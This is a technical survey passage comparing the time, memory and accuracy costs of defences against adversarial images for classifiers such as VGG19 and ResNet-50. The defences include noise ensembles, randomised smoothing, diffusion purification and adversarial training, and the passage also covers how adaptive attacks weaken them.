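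A phone cannot practically store 63 copies, and regenerating them is hardly more practical. At the assumed device's 50 GB per second, moving the weights for 63 regenerated copies would take about 2.2 seconds per image, not counting the time to draw the noise or run the networks. Seven copies would take about a quarter of a second. A server that classifies images in batches can use each perturbed copy for a whole batch, so it draws noise less often, but every image still needs m passes.

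Potdevin and colleagues classed the overhead of all four defences as constant, but their argument would apply to almost any defence. In the talk on the same work, Nowotka called RPENN's overhead "problematic" for mobile and embedded devices, and the figures in the table support that assessment.

### What the extra copies achieved

The researchers ran six attacks on their 35,104 ImageNet test images. One was the single-step method behind the panda example. The basic iterative method repeats that step with smaller changes, and DeepFool pushes the image towards the nearest boundary between two classes. The saliency map attack changes the pixels with the most influence. L-BFGS and Carlini-Wagner use optimisation to search for a small change that causes an error. The researchers counted any wrong label as a successful attack.

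Finding good noise levels took a long search. The values Gu and Rigazio recommended, from 0.01 to 0.5, worked poorly on VGG19. Potdevin and colleagues then tried 50 values of σ between 0.01 and 10 for L1, and 50 between 0.0001 and 0.1 for L+ and L*. For RPENN they combined 25 values of λ with seven ensemble sizes from 1 to 127. They averaged the results for L1, L+ and L* over ten random seeds, but ran each ensemble of 15 or more networks only once, so differences of 0.01 between large ensembles mean little.

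Nowotka's slides give the results in full. The table shows RPENN's efficacy at λ = 0.05.

| Attack | m = 1 | m = 7 | m = 15 | m = 63 | m = 127 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| DeepFool | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Saliency map | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.82 | not run |
| Single-step method | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
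| L-BFGS | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.085 | 0.089 | 0.089 |

A single perturbed network provides most of the benefit, and it needs no extra computation per image if its noise is drawn once and kept fixed. Against the basic iterative method, going from 1 network to 15 adds 14 passes and raises efficacy by 17 percentage points, while going from 15 to 127 adds another 112 passes and raises it by 2 points. Against Carlini-Wagner, the same two steps raise efficacy by 9 points and 1 point. Against L-BFGS, the larger ensembles do slightly worse than a single network.

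A simple model of voting explains both the levelling off and the decline. Suppose that each copy is right about an image with probability 0.6, that the copies err independently, and that all the wrong copies choose the same label. A vote among 7 copies is then right with probability 0.71, and a vote among 127 with probability 0.99. If each copy is right with probability 0.4, these probabilities fall to 0.29 and 0.01. Adding copies makes the vote more likely to return the answer that each copy tends to give, whether that answer is right or wrong. Once m is large enough to settle the vote on nearly every image, adding copies changes little. If most copies are wrong about most images, as with L-BFGS, a larger vote misclassifies some images that a smaller one would have got right by chance.

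Increasing the noise, rather than the number of copies, improves efficacy against L-BFGS. At λ = 0.11, a single network reaches an efficacy of 0.37, but its quality falls to about 0.96. Voting across copies raises the quality again, so Potdevin and colleagues selected 63 copies at λ = 0.11 when they required a quality above 0.98.

That choice looks computationally demanding beside the slides. At the same λ, 7 copies also have a quality of 0.98 after rounding, and their efficacy against L-BFGS is 0.37, compared with 0.36 for 63 copies. Against the other five attacks, 63 copies are 3 to 6 percentage points better but require nine times the computation. The 7-copy ensemble presumably missed the quality threshold by a fraction of a point.

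A vendor can also accept lower quality instead of running an ensemble. Against Carlini-Wagner, a single network at λ = 0.15 has an efficacy of 0.74, the same as 127 networks at λ = 0.05, but its quality is 0.94 rather than 0.99. The only benefit of the other 126 passes is saving 5 ordinary images in every 100 from misclassification. This matters for an app whose users rarely face attacks, but adding noise to the input saves those images with much less overhead.

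L1 performed best overall, which surprised the researchers, who had expected perturbed weights and an ensemble to do better. Only RPENN with a large ensemble achieved similar efficacy and quality, but it was less robust across installations and clearly less efficient, needing dozens of extra passes through VGG19, whereas L1 needed 150,528 random numbers. Averaged over the attacks, L1 reached its highest efficacy at a quality of about 0.94, compared with 0.91 for L+ and L*, 0.93 for a single RPENN network and 0.96 for RPENN ensembles.

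### Attacks that take the noise into account

All of these results are for adversarial images made to fool the undefended network. An attack that looks for the smallest harmful change tends to stop just past the boundary of the correct class, where a little random noise may be enough to move the image back. An attacker who expects the noise can push the image further past the boundary. Nowotka's talk lists the criticism by Athalye and colleagues as still to be considered, and on the last slide Nowotka answers "Not really" to the question of whether the work had produced a truly robust network.

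Later tests on the same network show how much averaging can undo. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) compares adding noise to the input with adding it to the values passed between hidden layers. The attacker sees only the network's output scores. The Square attack, for instance, tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that lower the score of the right class. After 10,000 queries per image, the undefended VGG19 classified none of the ImageNet test images correctly. When each defence was allowed to lower ordinary accuracy by about 2 percentage points, accuracy under attack was 17.8% with noise on the input and 22.2% with noise on the hidden values. With a limit of about 1 point, the figures were 6.9% and 21.6%.

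In the next test, the attacker sent every image ten times and averaged the scores. On a VGG19 fine-tuned for CIFAR-10, with the total still at 10,000 queries, robust accuracy fell from 27.1% to 3.2% with noise on the input, and from 58.4% to 23.1% with noise on the hidden values. L1's first place in 2019 therefore does not extend to attackers who adapt. Noise on the hidden values had a large advantage on VGG19, but in one ResNet50 setting input noise was ahead by 39.5% to 36.0%. Adding noise to the hidden values also takes little computation. The largest set of values between two VGG19 layers has 3.2 million numbers, so even there the noise would add less than 1% to the arithmetic at 100 operations per draw.

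Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, object generally that a determined attacker can average the noise away or use more queries. This is right, but the attacker has to do far more extra work than the defender. L1 adds a few hundredths of a percent to the defender's arithmetic, while averaging over ten draws means the attacker needs ten times as many queries for each step. Where a service limits the number of queries, noise on the input may be worth having even though it can't stop a patient attacker.

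### Training the network to tolerate noise

*Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2017) proposes a defence that also combines noise with a vote but avoids the extra memory. Random self-ensemble adds fresh noise to the values entering each filter layer, runs the image through the network n times, and adds up the probabilities. All the passes share the same weights. Liu and colleagues motivate sharing them with the example of AlexNet, an older classifier that takes up 240 MB, so that 100 stored copies would need 24 GB.

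Noise on these values also takes far fewer draws than noise on the weights. About 10.4 million numbers enter VGG19's 16 filter layers during one pass, a fourteenth of the number of weights. For L*, Gu and Rigazio wrote only that they added noise to the layers, and Potdevin and colleagues took this to mean the weights, partly because that was easy to implement. Adding noise to the values instead would have greatly reduced the overhead of L* with fresh draws.

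Liu and colleagues used 50 passes in their main tests, although accuracy on ordinary images stopped improving at about 10. Ten passes through VGG19 would take 196 billion multiply-accumulates. The weights would still take up 575 MB, whereas RPENN's ten stored copies would take up 5.7 GB.

The defence was effective in their tests, in which the Carlini-Wagner attacker knew how the randomisation worked. On CIFAR-10, at one attack strength, the defended VGG16 classified 86% of images correctly, compared with 9% for the undefended network and 48% for the best of the other defences. At the highest strength in that comparison, the defended network's accuracy fell to 35%. The vote improved accuracy by about 8 percentage points under weaker attacks but reduced it under the strongest, much as voting did against L-BFGS in the 2019 experiment.

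The network has to be trained with the noise, however. When Liu and colleagues added noise only after training, accuracy on ordinary images dropped to about 20%. Their input noise had a standard deviation of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 (51 on a scale from 0 to 255), more than twelve times as strong as the noise in L1. L1 needs no retraining because its noise is so weak. Random self-ensemble tolerates much more noise, but a vendor would have to retrain the network before shipping the update.

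### Measured overheads

*Faults That Fortify* (2026), a study of networks trained on graphics chips with reduced voltage, still describes randomisation as flexible and low in overhead, though it acknowledges averaging attacks and the loss of ordinary accuracy. Actual timings are rare, but *AESOP* (2026) gives one for a traffic-monitoring system that finds vehicles and people and then reads number plates. Processing 100 ordinary images took 151.1 seconds without a defence and 154.3 seconds with Gaussian noise on the input, an increase of 2%. The noise had a standard deviation of 5 on the scale from 0 to 255, slightly more than in L1.

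The true overhead may be smaller. In the same test, the system took 150.7 seconds with a filter that checked every image for signs of an attack. It took longer with no defence, so run times evidently varied for reasons other than the defence. Either way, the whole process stayed well within the 10% limit.

Other random changes to the image also add few operations. The defence in *MOAT* (2026) resizes each image by a random factor, smooths it and compresses it as a JPEG. This adds 0.007 billion operations regardless of the network that follows, which is 0.57% of the computation of DeiT-Tiny, a small image classifier, and 0.15% of that of the larger DeiT-Small. The loss of ordinary accuracy is a much greater drawback. Accuracy fell from 79.0% to 67.4% on DeiT-Tiny and from 83.5% to 76.5% on DeiT-Small, with both networks using a method that skips parts of the image to save computation.

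A defence that needs few operations can still run slowly. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) describes a defence that combines a network's internal features from slightly shifted versions of an image. With ResNet-50, the running time rose from 0.095 to 0.158 seconds as the range of shifts grew. The network's own computation took only 0.007 to 0.028 seconds, and much of the rest was spent shifting and interpolating images in slow Python loops. A careless implementation of L1 could also lose time, for example by drawing the noise on the main processor and copying it to the graphics chip for every image.

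## Defences that run extra computation on every input

Adding weak noise to the input takes almost no time, but an attacker can cancel it by averaging over many runs. Other defences need far more computation for each image. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the image and takes a vote. Test-time optimisation adjusts the image or the network in small steps before the final answer. Diffusion purification adds heavy noise to the image, then reconstructs it with a second network. These defences can make an answer take between 2 and 100,000 times as long, depending on the method and its settings.

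### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published it in 2019, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value, as L1 does. It repeats this with new noise to make N noisy copies, runs h on each and returns the most common label. The extra computation can give the user a certificate, which is a proof that no attack can alter the answer with a change below a certain size.

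Suppose h gives the winning label to a noisy copy with probability p. Then no change with an ℓ2 size below r can make another label win, where

r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) ≈ 2. An attacker who moves the image by a distance δ moves every noisy copy by the same amount. At worst, this lowers the winning class's probability from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/σ), which stays above one half if δ is less than r.

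The program has to estimate p from the N votes. For 99.9% confidence in the certificate, it uses the lowest p compatible with the count. If all N copies agree, that value is 0.001^(1/N). The table gives the resulting radius in multiples of σ, for a unanimous vote and for one in which 80% of the copies agree.

| Copies, N | Radius if all agree | Radius if 80% agree |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.39σ |
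| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 0.70σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 0.80σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 0.83σ |
| no limit | no limit | 0.84σ |

The first thousand copies provide almost all the benefit when the vote on an image is split. If the vote is unanimous, the radius keeps growing with more copies, but a thousand times as many make it only about two and a half times as large.

Drawing the noise takes little time, so the overhead factor is about N, the number of noisy copies. Users typically run about 100 copies for a prediction and up to 100,000 for a certificate. Memory grows much less, because all the copies share weights and the program can process them in batches. In *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, 49 passes through ResNet-50 took 0.028 seconds on a desktop graphics card. At that rate, 100 copies would take 0.06 seconds and 100,000 would take 57 seconds.

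A user who needs only one fixed radius can use far fewer copies. Even with a unanimous vote, certifying a radius of σ takes at least 40 copies, 2σ takes about 300, 3σ about 5,100 and 4σ about 218,000. No statistical method can reduce these numbers if the program sees only the labels, because a smaller unanimous vote would be too likely to occur by chance. A program can stop early on easy images, but an attacker can then look for images that keep it running.

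Increasing σ would extend the radius without more copies, but it also makes the images harder to recognise. Developers therefore normally train the base classifier on noisy images, so the method can't be added to networks already in use. *DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) lists published results for a ResNet-50 trained this way. Its answers were correct and certified for 56% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5 and 20% at a radius of 3. An ℓ2 change of 3, spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values, moves each by about 2 on the scale from 0 to 255. The usual ℓ∞ limits on ImageNet allow changes of 4 or more, so even the largest of these certificates doesn't cover the attacks in most other tests.

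### Adjusting the image in steps

An attack changes an image step by step to increase the network's error. Test-time optimisation tries to undo the damage with similar steps. Since the true label is unknown, the defence needs some other quantity L that it can calculate from the image alone, such as a detector's estimate that someone has tampered with it. It then repeats

x ← x − η · ∇ₓ L(x)

One type of defence adjusts the image K times, with a small step size η, and classifies the result. Some defences adjust the network's weights or hidden values in the same way instead.

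Each step needs a forward pass to calculate L and a backward pass to find the gradient. A backward pass that computes only the gradient for the image takes about as long as a forward pass, so the overhead factor should be about 2K + 1 if L comes from a network the size of h. Peak memory also rises because the program must keep the forward pass's intermediate results until the backward pass has used them. In the stochastic-resonance tests, a plain pass through ResNet-50 used 158 MB, and computing an attacker's gradient through the same network used 346 MB.

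Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, timed nine defences of this general type and attacked each with methods suited to it. Hedge Defense takes 20 steps, so the formula predicts a factor of 41, and they measured 46. The formula's predictions were far too low for other defences. One that corrects the network's hidden values needs only five forward and four backward passes but took 59 times as long as the base network. The measured factors include any inefficiency in the code, as they would on a real device.

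The table compares the robust accuracy that each defence's developers reported with the robust accuracy that Croce and colleagues measured and with that of the base network alone. All figures are for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, except those for the defence that corrects hidden values, where the limit was 2/255. Its developers reported 50%, but Croce and colleagues got only 34.5% when they repeated the same test on a network of their own, before they tried a stronger attack.

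| What the defence does | Slowdown | Reported | Re-measured | Base network alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a layer that solves a differential equation (SODEF) | 2× | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Takes one step on the image, guided by a second network | 4× | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Raises the network's confidence in its first guess (Anti-Adversary) | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Adjusts the image until a detector rates it clean (AID-Purifier) | 40× | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
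| Increases the error for all classes at once (Hedge Defense) | 46× | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Corrects the hidden values | 59× | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Denoises ten noisy copies and averages the answers (ADP) | 176× | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Restores natural structure by comparison with other images | 407× | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Makes altered versions of the image agree (SOAP) | 518× | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

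The slowest defence gave the least protection. ADP made the largest real improvement, from 0% to 33.7%. Several of the base networks in the last column did much better without any slowdown, because their developers had trained them on adversarial examples.

Most of the inflated results came from weak tests. Several developers generated adversarial images against the base network and tested the defended network on them. The standard attack package, AutoAttack, returns the original image whenever its attack fails. Attacks on a robust base network often fail, so the defended network received many unaltered images. SODEF scored 60.9% on images produced this way and 52.2% once Croce and colleagues ensured that every image was perturbed.

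The Anti-Adversary defence makes the network more confident in the label it has already chosen, and almost never changes that label. This disrupts attacks that follow the confidence scores, but RayS, an attack that uses only the label, reduced the defended and undefended networks to the same 66.6% accuracy.

Four of the defences made an already robust network weaker: SODEF, AID-Purifier, Hedge Defense and the defence that compares the image with others. AID-Purifier's loss of 5.5 percentage points is clear. The other three lost between 1 and 2 points in tests on about 1,000 images, and Hedge Defense had almost no effect on two other networks. Kulkarni and Weng (2024), in *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, later tested SODEF, Hedge Defense and Anti-Adversary on three robust networks with all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Every result was within half a point of the base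 network's. These three defences more likely have no effect than do harm, but a device would still take 2 to 46 times as long to run them.

### Rebuilding the image with a diffusion model

A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images, and most image generators use one. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses such a model to clean the input. It first mixes the image with Gaussian noise ε in a single operation:

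xₜ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

The number a falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level t rises. Enough noise hides the attacker's pattern but leaves the outline of the object. The diffusion model then removes the noise in n small steps, filling in details based on what it has learned about ordinary images. Finally, the classifier h classifies the result.

If one pass through the diffusion model D takes time T(D), the total is

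T(h+d) = T(h) + n · T(D)

and the overhead factor is 1 + n · T(D)/T(h). The extra time doesn't depend on h at all. DiffPure therefore satisfies an additive bound for classifiers of every size, which a vote over noisy copies cannot do. Its constant is enormous, however. Guesmi and Shafique measured 5.5 seconds per ImageNet image at a noise level of 0.05, 11.1 seconds at 0.10 and 17.1 seconds at 0.15, with about 7 GB of memory in each case. A plain pass through ResNet-50 took 7 milliseconds in the stochastic-resonance tests. The machines may have differed, so the ratio is rough, but it comes to between 800 and 2,400.

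The diffusion model accounts for nearly all of this time. In *Test-Time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost*, Yeh, Yu and Lu (2025) used 100 steps for a noise level of 0.10. At the same step size, Guesmi and Shafique's three settings would take 50, 100 and 150 steps, or about 0.11 seconds per step in each setting.

If purification needed only one pass through the same diffusion model, it would add about 0.11 seconds, and ResNet-50 would take roughly 17 times as long as without a defence. Memory use would stay near 7 GB because the model would be no smaller. Fewer steps would remove most of the delay, but a 10% limit on added time would still require a much smaller diffusion model or a classifier that takes over a second by itself.

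DiffPure also lowers accuracy on ordinary images, since the details it rebuilds may be wrong. On one ImageNet network, Guesmi and Shafique measured 67.8% accuracy on ordinary images with DiffPure and 84.7% with their own defence, which changes images only slightly.

An image can be purified without a diffusion model. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) describes a method that compares the incoming image with every image in the training set. It weights each training image by how likely an attacker would be to turn it into the image received, then averages the network's predictions for the training images using those weights. The device has to store the whole training set, so the overhead grows with the size of that set, which doesn't affect the overhead of the other defences. ImageNet's 1.28 million training images would take up about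 193 GB at one byte per colour value. Arce and colleagues consider the method impractical on a large scale, and they also develop a version that does the computation during training.

### Cheaper defences since 2022

Later designs have reduced the extra work to two passes or fewer. The least demanding is Robust Feature Inference, by Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Feature Inference*. The last layer of a classifier combines a list of features, which the earlier layers have computed, into a score for each class. Singh and colleagues look at how these features vary together across the training images and split the variation into independent directions. They rate direction i for class c by

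λᵢ · (βc · uᵢ)²

where uᵢ is the direction, λᵢ is how much the features vary along it, and βc holds the last layer's weights for that class. A direction scores highly if it varies a lot and the class depends on it. The method keeps the top directions for each class and removes the rest from the last layer's weights.

A vendor can do this once and send out the new weights as a patch. The network keeps its size and its number of operations. On ResNet-50, each image took 0.3703 milliseconds with the defence and 0.3692 without it. Another network ran slightly faster with the defence, so the differences are measurement error.

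The benefit is small as well. On a robust CIFAR-10 network, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 59.5% to 60.7%, or to 61.0% with the best number of directions kept. On CIFAR-100 it rose from 31.1% to between 31.3% and 31.9%. The method can't replace robust training. On an ordinary network it raised accuracy under attack only from 1.0% to 4.4% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 95.3% to 88.5%.

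Kulkarni and Weng's defence, IG-Defense, runs the network twice on each input. The first pass gives a provisional class. In one of the last layers, the second pass turns off all but the 50 units that matter most to that class. The theory is that an attack works by activating units that belong to other classes. Finding the important units took 2 minutes with one method and 28 with another, and the vendor needs to do it only once per network.

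The defence raised accuracy on one robust CIFAR-10 network from 56.1% to 57.9%, counting an image as lost if any of nine attacks succeeded. Measured with AutoAttack alone, the defended network's accuracy was 59.6%. Some of the nine attacks targeted the provisional guess, which is the defence's weak point. Kulkarni and Weng add a little noise to the image in the first pass to protect the guess, and without this noise the improvement disappears. The noise also makes a full second pass necessary, because without it the two passes would be identical up to the silenced layer and the program could reuse that part of the first.

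The stochastic-resonance defence runs the network on 9, 25 or 49 versions of the image, shifted by up to one, two or three pixels in each direction, and averages the features. Peak memory for an ImageNet image rose from 158 MB to 225, 384 and 650 MB respectively. The network's own computation took only four times as long for 49 versions as for one, because a single image leaves part of a graphics card idle. A busy server has no such idle capacity, so its throughput could fall by a factor closer to 49.

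Most of the additional passes achieve little. On ResNet-50, accuracy under the strongest attack in the comparison rose from 8.5% to 18.4% with 9 versions and to 21.2% with 49. The explanation is probably that the attack disturbs all the versions in similar ways. If the disturbances have an average correlation ρ, averaging N of them reduces their typical size to

√((1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N)

of the original. Without any correlation, 9 versions would reduce it to 33% and 49 to 14%. In the last layer of another network, under an attack that allowed for the shifts, the measured correlation was 0.36. With that value the formula gives 66% and 61%, and no number of versions can bring it below 60%.

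In DRIFT, Guesmi and Shafique place one of four small filters, chosen at random for each image, in front of an unchanged network. They train the filters so that an attacker's gradients through different filters point in different directions. They report that the defence takes 0.4 milliseconds and 0.03 GB per image on ResNet-50 and is up to 43,000 times faster than DiffPure.

Those figures must be for the filter alone, because ResNet-50's 25.6 million weights take up 0.1 GB at four bytes each, and a plain pass used 0.158 GB in the stochastic-resonance tests. The 0.03 GB is believable as overhead, because a filter performs 43 million multiply-accumulates, about 1% of ResNet-50's 4.1 billion. If the classifier takes 7 milliseconds, the overhead factor is about 1.06. Adding the classifier's time to both defences reduces DRIFT's speed advantage over DiffPure from a factor of 43,000 to about 2,300.

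DRIFT's protection is less certain than its speed. The main tests averaged the attacker's gradients over five random filter draws per step. On one network, with a limit of 4/255, robust accuracy was 57.6% with five draws, 44.4% with ten and 38.6% with twenty. Five draws from four filters include all four only 23% of the time. An attacker who knows the filters could instead run each one once and get the exact average in four passes. The network's true robust accuracy is therefore probably no higher than 38.6%. That would still be a remarkable result for 1% more arithmetic on a network without robust training, if it holds under such an attack.

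### Whether a slow attack means a strong defence

Some researchers treat the extra time and memory an attacker needs as an advantage of a defence. Computing a gradient through all 49 versions in the stochastic-resonance defence took 10.6 GB of memory, compared with 346 MB without the defence, and its developers call such attacks impractical on standard hardware. Yeh and colleagues deliberately designed a purifier to be slow to attack. It sends the image through two diffusion processes, so an attacker must compute gradients through both.

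The argument that attacking these defences takes too much memory is weak. The stochastic-resonance researchers timed their defence on an Nvidia 1080 Ti, a 2017 card whose 11 GB of memory is just enough for the attack. An attacker with less memory can process the shifted versions one at a time and add up their shares of the gradient. This takes longer but needs little more memory than attacking a single version. For diffusion models, the adjoint method similarly keeps memory use constant however many steps the purifier takes.

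An attack with K steps and E random draws per step runs the defended classifier about K · E times forwards and as many times backwards. If a defence makes the classifier f times slower, both the attack and every ordinary prediction become about f times slower. Extra passes through a network therefore don't give the defender the advantage found in cryptography, where a slightly longer key adds little to the user's work but multiplies the attacker's many times over.

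Yeh and colleagues timed DiffPure and their own two-path purifier on four test images, in batches of two, on one graphics card. Purifying the images with DiffPure took 35 seconds, and attacking it took 2,509 seconds. With the two-path purifier, the times were 73 and 7,517 seconds. The two-path design therefore added 38 seconds to the defender's work and about 5,000 seconds to the attacker's, which is about 130 times as much. If more than about 130 ordinary images arrive for each adversarial one, the defender does more of the extra work than the attacker, and most services receive far more ordinary images than that. The slower attack also took only about two hours, and an adversarial sticker that works on many devices needs to be designed only once.

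A slow defence reliably hinders the people who test it. Guesmi and Shafique couldn't run the strongest attack on DiffPure because their hardware didn't have enough memory, so their comparison lacks that result. Yeh and colleagues found that DiffPure's original tests had calculated the gradient too coarsely, in one call for the whole purification. When they calculated it at each of the 100 steps, robust accuracy fell from 76.6% to 64.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 46.9% to 28.1% on ImageNet. Their CIFAR-10 test used only 64 images, so the exact size of that drop is uncertain.

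The same doubt applies to their own purifier, which kept 93.8% accuracy under an attack designed for purifiers with a single path but 53.1% under a more general one. They acknowledge that approximate gradients may have led them to overestimate its robustness. A high accuracy figure deserves less trust when the test is too slow for most people to repeat.

Random noise does cost the attacker more than the defender, as it did with L1, but it needs no slow defence.

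### When the extra time is worth it

The best reason to accept a large overhead is a certificate. Better attacks lowered the robust accuracy of all nine defences that Croce and colleagues tested, whereas a certified radius holds even against attacks not yet invented, apart from the small chance of error in the vote. A certified 56% and a measured 65% are therefore different kinds of result, as Guesmi and Shafique point out when comparing DRIFT with randomised smoothing. However, the certificate covers only small changes to the colour values, not a sticker on a road sign or an object seen from an unusual angle.

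A vendor can certify a set of test images before release. At 57 seconds each, 1,000 images take about 16 hours on one card. The device then needs only about 100 copies for each prediction. But the share of test images with a certificate doesn't guarantee anything about the next image a user takes. Certifying that image means running the full number of copies while the user waits.

DiffPure can also be worth running when errors are serious and there are few images to check. A hospital that checks 200 scans a day could run it at its slowest setting in under an hour on one card. A security camera that records 30 frames per second would need about 166 cards at the fastest setting. The overhead factor of 2,400 hardly matters for the hospital. The bigger concerns are that DiffPure turns some correct answers into wrong ones, and that its accuracy under attack has fallen each time researchers improved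 the attack.

Buyers in either position should first consider a network trained to resist attacks. Five of the base networks in Croce and colleagues' study were trained this way. They answered between 49% and 67% of inputs correctly under attack and took no longer to run than an ordinary network of the same size.

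## Defences paid for in training and network size

Adversarial training makes a network robust before the vendor ships it. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the training images. Adversarial training attacks each image first, using the network as it stands at that moment, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the attacked image:

minimise over θ the average of [ max J(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

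The symbols mean the same as in the panda attack, and δ is the attacker's change. Finding the true maximum would take far too long, so the program takes K small steps that increase the error and moves the image back inside the limit after each one. Researchers call this attack projected gradient descent.

Adversarial training changes the values of a network's weights but keeps the same layers and number of weights. The trained network needs no noise or second pass, so the overhead factor is exactly 1 for both time and memory. Potdevin and colleagues left adversarial training out of their comparison because it requires retraining, but it is the standard deterministic defence and the natural benchmark for the others.

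### What a training step costs

An ordinary training step runs the network forwards once and backwards once. If each attack step adds another run in both directions, a training step with K attack steps takes K + 1 times as much computation, or 11 times for K = 10. This is an overestimate because it treats all backward passes as equal. An ordinary backward pass computes gradients for the weights and for the values between layers, which takes about as much arithmetic as two forward passes. An attack step doesn't need the weight gradients, so its backward pass takes about as much as one. The ratio is then about (2K + 3)/3, or 7.7 for K = 10.

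Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) counted the operations in their training program in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Each training step took as much arithmetic as 27 forward passes, 9 times the 3 needed for ordinary training. Ten attack steps accounted for 20 of the 27, and the rest came from TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training that uses the original and the attacked image together. Ten attack steps is still the usual research default, according to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026).

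Training with K = 1 saves most of this but is less reliable, because the network can suddenly lose its resistance to attacks with many steps, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. In RobustBench's tables, a small network that Wong and colleagues trained with a single step in 2020 has a robust accuracy of 43.2% on CIFAR-10. The best network of the same design reaches 58.5%, though its developers also trained it on generated images. *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* (2022) changes how the network shrinks the image between layers, which makes single-step training more stable but 1.26 times as long. In the same comparison, multi-step training took 4.23 times as long as single-step training, and TRADES took 8.04 times as long.

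The leading networks on CIFAR-10 also train on millions of images generated by diffusion models. *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* reports that this increases training time by a factor of twenty. Unlike DiffPure, this approach doesn't need the diffusion model after deployment.

### When a one-off cost is cheaper

The number of predictions determines whether extra training takes less total time than a delay on every prediction, as in the comparison of SELENA with MemGuard.

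*One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure* (2019) reports both training and prediction times. Ordinary training took 56 minutes and adversarial training took 460, a difference of 404 minutes. Each network labelled 10,000 CIFAR-10 images in 4 seconds. A defence that transforms each image before classifying it took about as long to train as the ordinary network, but it took 17 seconds to label the images, or 1.3 milliseconds more per image. The table shows how many predictions it takes for this delay and two others to add up to 404 minutes.

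| Extra time per image | Predictions until it adds up to 404 minutes |
|---|---|
| 0.16 microseconds (0.04%, the estimate for L1 on VGG19) | 150 billion |
| 1.3 milliseconds (transforming the image) | 18.6 million |
| 5.5 seconds (DiffPure's fastest setting on ImageNet) | 4,400 |

The developers of the transforming defence called the computation it adds at run time negligible compared with training. This is true in a laboratory, which might classify a few hundred thousand images, but a million phones would pass the break-even point after 19 images each. Weak input noise takes so little computation that adversarial training may never break even against it, but the two defences don't offer similar protection. An attacker can average away L1's noise, whereas the robust accuracies of adversarially trained networks were measured under attacks that already use exact gradients.

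### Which network to compare with

The overhead factor is 1 if the vendor would otherwise have shipped the same network with ordinary weights. But adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images, and developers usually compensate with a larger network. The overhead then depends on which ordinary network is used as the base classifier.

In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues list clean and robust accuracy for dozens of networks. They accept only defences with a deterministic forward pass and no optimisation loop, so almost every entry is an adversarially trained network. Their ordinary reference network for CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10, has 28 layers, each ten times as wide as in the basic design. It correctly classifies 94.78% of unaltered images and 0.00% of attacked ones.

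The most robust network in the tables is Bartoldson and colleagues' WideResNet-94-16, with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. Their smaller WideResNet-82-8 reaches 93.11% and 71.59%. An ordinary ResNet-18 has 93.02% clean accuracy. Based on its layer sizes, the WideResNet-94-16 has about 366 million weights and performs about 53 billion multiply-accumulates per image. The corresponding estimates are 79 million and 11.5 billion for the WideResNet-82-8, 36.5 million and 5.2 billion for the WideResNet-28-10, and 11 million and 0.56 billion for the ResNet-18.

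| Robust network | Ordinary network it replaces | Weights | Arithmetic | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 type, 58.5% robust | ResNet-18 | 1× | 1× | −5.7 points |
| WideResNet-82-8, 71.6% robust | WideResNet-28-10 | 2.2× | 2.2× | −1.7 points |
| WideResNet-82-8, 71.6% robust | ResNet-18 | 7× | 21× | +0.1 points |
| WideResNet-94-16, 73.7% robust | WideResNet-28-10 | 10× | 10× | −1.1 points |
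| WideResNet-94-16, 73.7% robust | ResNet-18 | 33× | 96× | +0.7 points |

ResNet-18 is enough for 93% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A robust network with the same accuracy needs about 7 times the memory for weights and 21 times the arithmetic, as much arithmetic as a vote among 21 copies of ResNet-18. The gap is narrower on ImageNet, where the adversarially trained Swin-B roughly matches the clean accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 (76.6% and 76.5%) with 3.4 times the weights and nearly four times the arithmetic. Swin-B's robust accuracy is 55.9% against perturbations of up to 4/255.

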